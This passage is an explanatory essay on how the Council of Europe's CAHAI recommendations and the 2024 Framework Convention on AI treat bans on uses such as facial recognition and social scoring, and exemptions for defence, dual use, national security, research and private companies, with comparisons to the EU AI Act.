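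Governments' views are harder to trace. According to the Council of Europe's report, an unnamed delegation at the July plenary called the approach to facial recognition "one-sided". It was referring to the Policy Development Group's document on impact assessment, not the text on red lines, and it wanted assessments to balance all legitimate interests. The criticism is fair if the document treated every use of facial recognition alike, since unlocking a phone with one's own face is very different from scanning a crowd. It is weaker against a ban limited to public spaces, which would still allow people to unlock their phones this way.

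### The examples go and come back

At its September meeting, the Legal Frameworks Group agreed to replace the concrete examples in the text with criteria for when a use of AI could be banned or put under a moratorium. Members also thought the point needed further reflection, according to the Council of Europe's report.

Six weeks later they reversed the decision. The Council of Europe's report on the November meeting says members recognised the importance of specific issues such as the targeting of children, but chose "more general illustrations" they could agree on. These were certain uses of biometrics and social scoring.

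The report gives no reason for the reversal. The consultation is a weak explanation, because the group removed the examples after the plenary had told it in July to take the results into account. A likelier explanation is that the criteria turned out to be very abstract, and members wanted to give readers some idea of what a red line might be.

Russia reserved its position on the paragraph, so it did not commit itself to the wording. It did the same for four other paragraphs at that meeting, which covered dual use, AI in the public sector, sustainability and the independence of supervisory bodies. The report does not record whether Russia objected to the examples, the criteria or the whole idea of bans. Russia was not necessarily the delegation that complained about facial recognition in July.

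### Paragraph 21, applied to a housing list

In paragraph 21 of the Council of Europe's Elements, CAHAI recommended that the treaty allow for a full or partial ban or moratorium on AI systems that present an unacceptable risk. It said that "some" systems that use biometrics to identify or categorise people, or to infer their characteristics or emotions, "may require particular attention", especially if they lead to mass surveillance. It said the same of social scoring that determines access to essential services, but did not recommend banning either use.

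Suppose a city has many more applicants for public housing than it has flats. It scores residents on their rent records, neighbours' complaints, unpaid library fines and social media posts, and offers flats to those with the highest scores. Housing would probably count as an essential service, so the system would deserve particular attention. Whether a state should ban it would depend on the following points.

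1. **Objective evidence of unacceptable risk.** Disliking the idea of a score is not enough. Evidence might show that the city repeatedly turns away disabled tenants because neighbours complain about noise they can't avoid, or that families become homeless because of a parent's posts.
2. **No feasible and equally efficient alternative.** The city could delete the social media data, ignore complaints and have an official review every refusal. If this dealt with the risk as well as a ban would, the state should not ban the system.
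3. **Legitimate exceptions.** CAHAI left these undefined. A state might still allow the city to rank applicants by medical need, for example.
4. **Review.** If the city later showed that a redesigned system no longer posed an unacceptable risk, the state would need a procedure for lifting the ban.

The second point is the most open to argument. A ban removes the risk from the system completely, so hardly any safeguard is equally efficient on a strict reading. On a looser reading, a city could avoid a ban by offering almost any serious safeguard. Delegations that favoured bans and those that favoured mitigation could therefore both accept the wording, but its meaning would have become clear only when a real case came up.

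Paragraph 21 settled most of the sub-group's questions. The same conditions apply to bans and moratoriums, and those on evidence and alternatives must all be met. The distinction between a ban and a moratorium matters much less because a state can reverse either. Uses that are only high-risk fall outside the red lines.

The draft of October 2020 recommended the precautionary principle, under which people should avoid a potentially dangerous action if they can't design effective safeguards, even when the probability of harm is scientifically uncertain. Paragraph 21 instead requires someone to identify an unacceptable risk "on an objective basis" before a use can be banned. This protects developers from bans based on speculation, but it makes it hard to stop a new system that nobody has studied. CAHAI did not say whether each state or a body set up under the treaty would identify the risk.

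### The treaty's clause and the EU's list

The Framework Convention of 2024 does not itself ban any use of AI. Article 16(4) obliges each party to assess the need for a moratorium, a ban or other appropriate measures for certain uses "where it considers such uses incompatible with" human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This duty to assess is firmer than the mere possibility in paragraph 21. But each government judges incompatibility for itself, so one that considers live facial recognition compatible with these principles has no duty under this clause to restrict it.

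The negotiators left out both of CAHAI's examples. They also left out the requirement that no equally efficient alternative exists, so a state that wants a ban has one less condition to meet.

The EU chose a list. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of its AI Act has prohibited eight practices, some of them with exceptions:

- manipulating or deceiving people in ways that cause significant harm;
- exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation in ways that cause such harm;
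- social scoring that leads to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate;
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits;
- building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or CCTV;
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
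- using biometrics to infer characteristics such as race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation;
- real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement, except for narrow purposes such as finding a kidnapped person or preventing a terrorist attack.

The housing list is easier to judge under these rules than under paragraph 21. If the city refused someone a flat because of library fines or social media posts, it would probably be using information from an unrelated context, which the Act prohibits even if the city offers safeguards. A score based only on rent records could be lawful if its consequences were proportionate, though the city would probably have to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

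A list of banned uses covers only what legislators have thought of, and the EU has already had to extend its list. In June 2026 the European Parliament approved a ban on "nudifier" apps (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It covers AI systems that produce realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without their explicit consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

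CAHAI's draft of October 2020 included deepfakes among its ten candidates for a ban, more than six years before the EU's ban on sexual images of identifiable people. But the draft named the whole technology, which is also used for film effects and satire. The EU's ban depends on what the material shows and whether the person agreed to it, which is much closer to what the members who objected to CAHAI's list had asked for.

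## Who and what should be exempt?

CAHAI's members debated whether the treaty should exempt military uses of AI, dual-use systems, national security and research. They also had to decide how far it should cover private companies. In September 2021 the Legal Frameworks Group decided to add a sentence about exceptions to its draft, but paragraph 12 of the Council of Europe's Elements says only that the treaty should address them "as necessary". The negotiators of the Framework Convention later set most of the limits on its scope in Article 3.

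### National defence

CAHAI had little choice about exempting defence, because Article 1(d) of the Council of Europe's Statute, its founding treaty, places matters relating to national defence outside the organisation's remit. Proposing rules for battlefield targeting, for example, would have exceeded that remit.

Several delegations raised military uses anyway when the Legal Frameworks Group discussed red lines on 31 May 2021, according to the Council of Europe's report. In July, the unnamed delegation that had called the approach to facial recognition one-sided also objected to a reference to weapon systems in the document on impact assessment. The Statute supports that objection for military weapons, but not for weapons that police forces use.

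Paragraph 6 of the Elements puts defence outside the scope of any Council of Europe instrument, including non-binding ones. Article 3(4) of the Framework Convention (Council of Europe, 2024) has the same exclusion. The explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) notes that the drafters took the wording from the Statute and that other international law still applies to military AI.

The Council of Europe's Statute explains why the organisation could not regulate military AI, but does not show that military AI needs less regulation. The exclusion's scope is also unclear because the treaty does not define "matters relating to national defence". If an army used AI to sort job applications for its canteens, a government could argue that this relates to defence, even though the applicants face the same risks as with any other employer.

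### Dual use

A dual-use system has both military and civilian uses. Software that recognises vehicles in aerial photographs, for example, can count traffic for a city or help an air force choose targets.

According to the Council of Europe's report, the Legal Frameworks Group told the Secretariat in April 2021 to exclude military applications from the model provisions, but not to let a system's potential for dual use by itself rule out regulating its civilian use. Two months later, however, Valcke and Villa asked the plenary whether the text should address dual use at all, which they described as one of several questions "of a more political nature".

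Delegations at the July plenary disagreed about dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. According to the Council of Europe's report, some wanted to exclude it from the treaty completely, partly because the two uses are hard to separate. Others wanted the treaty to cover the civilian uses, mainly to prevent evasion. Without such coverage, a company that sells vehicle recognition software to a city could avoid the rules by pointing out that an air force might want the software too.

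The uses are easier to separate once somebody is using the software, because a regulator can ask who they are and what they are doing. A traffic department that counts cars, for example, is clearly a civilian user. At the design stage, the developer may not know who will buy the product, and both versions may share the same data and code. CAHAI had to address this harder case because it wanted the treaty to cover design and development as well as use. In November, some delegations wanted to leave the decision to the Committee of Ministers, citing the difficulty of drawing the line over a system's whole lifecycle.

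The argument about circumvention seems stronger. Translation, navigation and image recognition all have military uses, so excluding every dual-use system would have removed a large part of civilian AI from the treaty. Excluding only the military uses would have left armies unrestricted by the treaty while still protecting civilians.

CAHAI nevertheless postponed deciding whether the scope could cover dual use and national security. In paragraph 6 it said that this "should be further considered", taking possible difficulties into account. This was a retreat from the group's instruction in April.

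Russia did not accept even this cautious wording in November, and reserved its position on paragraph 6. The Council of Europe's report links the reservation to dual use but gives no reason for it. Russia may have wanted a complete exclusion, but it could equally have objected to another part of the wording. In December it joined the unanimous adoption of the Elements, attaching a statement that does not mention dual use. Russia was no longer a member when the treaty negotiations began.

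The articles of the Framework Convention do not mention dual use. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the treaty covers dual-use systems insofar as their intended use is unrelated to national security. This is close to what the Legal Frameworks Group wanted in April 2021, and a defeat for those who wanted dual-use systems exempted. But this passage is in the commentary on national security, not defence, and the explanatory report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty. A court would probably find that the treaty also covers civilian versions of military software, since a use such as counting traffic is not a matter of national defence.

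### National security

National security is broader than defence because it includes intelligence work and some counter-terrorism, and much of this work involves watching people inside the country. At the meeting on 31 May 2021, the Secretariat told delegations that surveillance and the work of security services may fall within the Council of Europe's remit, depending on the context.

The Secretariat's answer fits existing law, since the European Convention on Human Rights already applies to intelligence services. A state that taps someone's phone, for example, must show that the law allows it and that it is necessary. CAHAI therefore could not rely on the Statute to exclude national security, so any exemption would have to be a political choice.

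The best reason for an exemption is secrecy. An intelligence service cannot tell a suspected spy that an AI system has flagged him without ruining the investigation. But this justifies only withholding information from him. The service could still assess the system's risks, keep records and let an independent body inspect them. CAHAI had a model for this narrower exception in paragraph 40 of the Elements, which allows necessary and proportionate limits on individual safeguards. A complete exemption is also awkward for a committee that had singled out mass surveillance, since intelligence services are among the bodies most able to carry it out.

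The Elements left the treatment of national security open, in the same sentence as dual use. The negotiators chose a broad exemption. Under Article 3(2), a state "shall not be required to apply" the treaty to activities related to protecting its national security interests. It may still choose to do so, whereas defence is outside the treaty's scope. The exemption depends on the purpose of the activity, so it also covers a private contractor that analyses phone records for an intelligence service.

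Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), an article on an international law blog, calls this a "blanket exemption". The description is fair in one respect, because a government has to show only that an activity relates to protecting national security interests, which the treaty does not define, and not that applying the treaty would damage them. The government running a secret system is therefore usually the first to decide whether the exemption applies, and the people affected may never learn of that decision.

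Intelligence services still have legal obligations despite the exemption. Article 3(2) assumes that they act consistently with international law, including human rights law, and with respect for democratic institutions. According to the explanatory report, any interference with human rights must have a basis in law and, where the relevant human rights treaties require it, be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. But people lose the protections designed for AI, such as the duty to assess and document a system's risks.

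The treaty covers ordinary police work, including the investigation of threats to public security, as long as national security is not at stake. This boundary could be hard to apply. A planned bombing, for example, is a crime, a threat to public security and possibly a threat to national security.

### Research

In its proposal on research, the Secretariat borrowed from the Oviedo Convention on biomedicine. Valcke and Villa wrote in June 2021 that the proposal was meant to promote AI research while making sure that researchers acted responsibly. States would have had to set up formal ethics reviews for researchers to undergo before starting work. The Secretariat also proposed specialised ethics committees, public debate and "regulatory sandboxes", in which developers test new systems under a regulator's supervision.

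The comparison with medicine suits some AI research much better than the rest. Testing emotion recognition on pupils in a real classroom exposes them to risks they did not choose, as a badly run drug trial would, while a student improving a chess program on a laptop puts nobody at such risk. The proposal, at least as the co-chairs summarised it, did not distinguish between the two, and requiring an ethics review for every project like the student's would waste a good deal of time.

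The July plenary had no clear majority on how to regulate research. Its report concluded that it might be prudent to drop the subject from the discussion of a binding treaty and perhaps return to it in a non-binding text.

In September some members argued that bans and moratoriums should apply only to uses of AI, not to research and development. According to the Council of Europe's report, the group compromised on a text that would "recommend" bans for applications but only "consider" them for research, design and development. Paragraph 21 of the Elements accordingly recommends that the treaty allow for bans on applications, but says only that the possibility "should also be considered" for research on certain systems.

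Banning research on a system would prevent work that could show it is dangerous or make it safer. But if a use is unacceptable in every setting, letting companies perfect the technology makes a later ban harder to enforce, because the product will already exist.

Parts of the Oviedo proposal survived. Paragraph 24 recommends sandboxes, and paragraph 25 recommends public deliberation and refers to Article 28 of the Oviedo Convention. The proposal's ethics committees and compulsory reviews are missing. Paragraph 23 would generally let people carry out research freely, subject to certain limitations, with due consideration for safety and in full compliance with human rights standards.

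The Elements set light rules for research, but the Framework Convention exempts most of it. Article 3(3) excludes research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The treaty would therefore cover the classroom experiment but not the chess program. States must still follow its provisions on safe innovation and on sharing information about risks that appear in research.

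The research exemption is narrower than it looks for anyone who plans to sell a product. According to the explanatory report, systems that become available for use must in principle comply with the treaty, "including in regard to their design and development". A developer who ignores discrimination in the training data therefore cannot rely on the exemption after the launch. The treaty does not specify whether a system used only by the company that built it counts as "available for use".

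### Private companies

CAHAI wanted the treaty to cover companies. The Elements include both public and private actors in the treaty's scope (paragraphs 9, 11, 12 and 14). Several delegations had worried in 2021 about the power of large internet companies, and CAHAI asked the treaty's drafters in paragraph 37 to consider how online platforms and the concentration of data could undermine democracy.

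The public sector would nevertheless have had additional duties. Valcke and Villa reported that their group considered the risk to human rights, democracy and the rule of law higher there, particularly in policing, courts, public administration and elections. Besides the right to human review, paragraph 34 therefore requires public bodies to give people meaningful information about the role of AI in their decisions. Paragraph 35 also requires states to ensure that private companies acting on their behalf meet the standards.

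It makes sense to require more of the state than of companies, because the state can imprison people and they can't switch to a competitor. But companies also make decisions that can change someone's life. The Framework Convention's explanatory report mentions creditworthiness and recruitment among the uses that could harm human rights, and private banks and employers make many of the decisions in both areas.

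The negotiations reopened the question of whether the treaty should cover companies. CAHAI's successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), met in September 2022. Afterwards, the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) told its members in *Second Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2022) that it would watch in particular whether the treaty applied to the private sector. In *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2023), the ICC listed the United States, Canada, Mexico and Israel among the observers at the next meeting and said the European Commission contributed actively. The draft published in December 2023 still left all provisions open to reservations (Council of Europe, 2023).

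In January 2024 the news site Euractiv reported that the United States was leading an attempt to exempt private companies from the treaty, and that the European Commission was preparing to push back. The official explanatory report does not identify the states that wanted a narrower scope. One likely reason for making concessions was that a treaty without the United States, home to many of the largest AI developers, would have had much less reach.

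Civil society groups answered that companies and public bodies should have the same obligations. In early 2024 a coalition of them sent the negotiators an open letter that also rejected blanket exemptions for national security and defence. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, sought signatures for a citizens' declaration, according to its page *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). The same page reports that the European Data Protection Supervisor expressed concerns about the draft's scope in March 2024, even though its representatives belonged to the EU's delegation.

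Some of these groups had been dissatisfied from the start. The day after CAHAI adopted the Elements, participating organisations said in ECNL's *Joint Statement on the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI)* (2021) that its recommendations fell "far short" of what was needed. The treaty moved further from their position, at least on companies.

The negotiators compromised by giving states a choice. Under Article 3(1)(a), each party must apply the treaty to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other private actors, Article 3(1)(b) requires it to "address risks and impacts", either by applying Chapters II to VI, which contain the treaty's main duties, or by taking "other appropriate measures". Each party must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change the declaration at any time.

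Both options are legally binding, but the second requires much less. The explanatory report says it does not necessarily call for new legislation and administrative or voluntary measures can be enough. A government could therefore rely partly on company self-regulation, which most respondents to CAHAI's consultation had considered insufficient. The drafters expected such governments to develop their approaches over time, but the treaty sets no deadline.

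The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) received a draft that already contained this split. CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reports that PACE welcomed the treaty but regretted that it "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors". Opinio Juris adds that the lack of clarity about companies makes the law less predictable. The criticism seems right, because a company operating in two countries may have quite different duties under the same treaty.

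Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, links the treaty's different treatment of public and private actors to its origins in the Council of Europe. Human rights treaties normally bind states, which then have to protect people from companies, so some difference is unsurprising. But the treaty's origins cannot fully explain it, since the Elements came from the same organisation and covered both on the same terms. CAHAI could be ambitious more easily because its recommendations were not binding.

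By June 2026, 19 states and the EU had signed the treaty, but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May. The Dutch government's treaty database, in Verdragenbank's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, lists three declarations about companies:

- Norway will apply Chapters II to VI to private actors.
- The EU will apply them too, through its AI Act, and says that other EU law may contribute.
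- Ukraine will take other appropriate measures, which it does not describe.

The EU's choice probably adds few obligations for companies in the EU, since the AI Act already binds them. Ukraine's declaration gives companies and the public almost no idea of what to expect, although the declarations are meant to provide legal certainty and transparency. The other 17 signatories, including the United States and the United Kingdom, can wait until they ratify to make their declarations.

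### One face recognition system, four users

Suppose a company sells the same face recognition system to an army, an intelligence service, a police force and a shop.

| User and purpose | Elements | Framework Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Army, to identify enemy fighters | Outside the scope | Outside the scope |
| Intelligence service, to find a foreign spy | Left open | The state may choose not to apply the treaty |
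| Police, to find a burglar | Within the scope, with extra public-sector duties | Within the scope |
| Shop, to spot people it has banned | Within the scope | The state must address the risks but chooses how |

The answers depend on what each user does with the system. If the intelligence service used it only to record when its cleaners arrived at work, the treaty would probably apply, because this would hardly count as protecting national security. If the police were looking for a suspected terrorist instead of a burglar, their government might claim the exemption. A private security firm that ran the cameras for the police would have to meet the same standards as the police.

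The treaty would not apply while the company developed the system in its laboratory, but it would apply to a trial on passengers at a railway station, because the cameras could interfere with their privacy. Once the system was on sale for civilian use, its design would in principle have to comply as well, even if the army was the biggest customer.

The two texts differ most over the shop. Suppose it is the only pharmacy in a village, and it turns a customer away because the system wrongly identifies her as a shoplifter. Under the Elements, she would have a strong case that this affected her "significant interests", which would entitle her to a remedy and to know that AI was involved. The Framework Convention's provisions on remedies would apply to the pharmacy if it were in Norway and Norway ratified with its present declaration. If it were in Ukraine and Ukraine ratified with its own present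 declaration, her protection would depend on the measures Ukraine chose.
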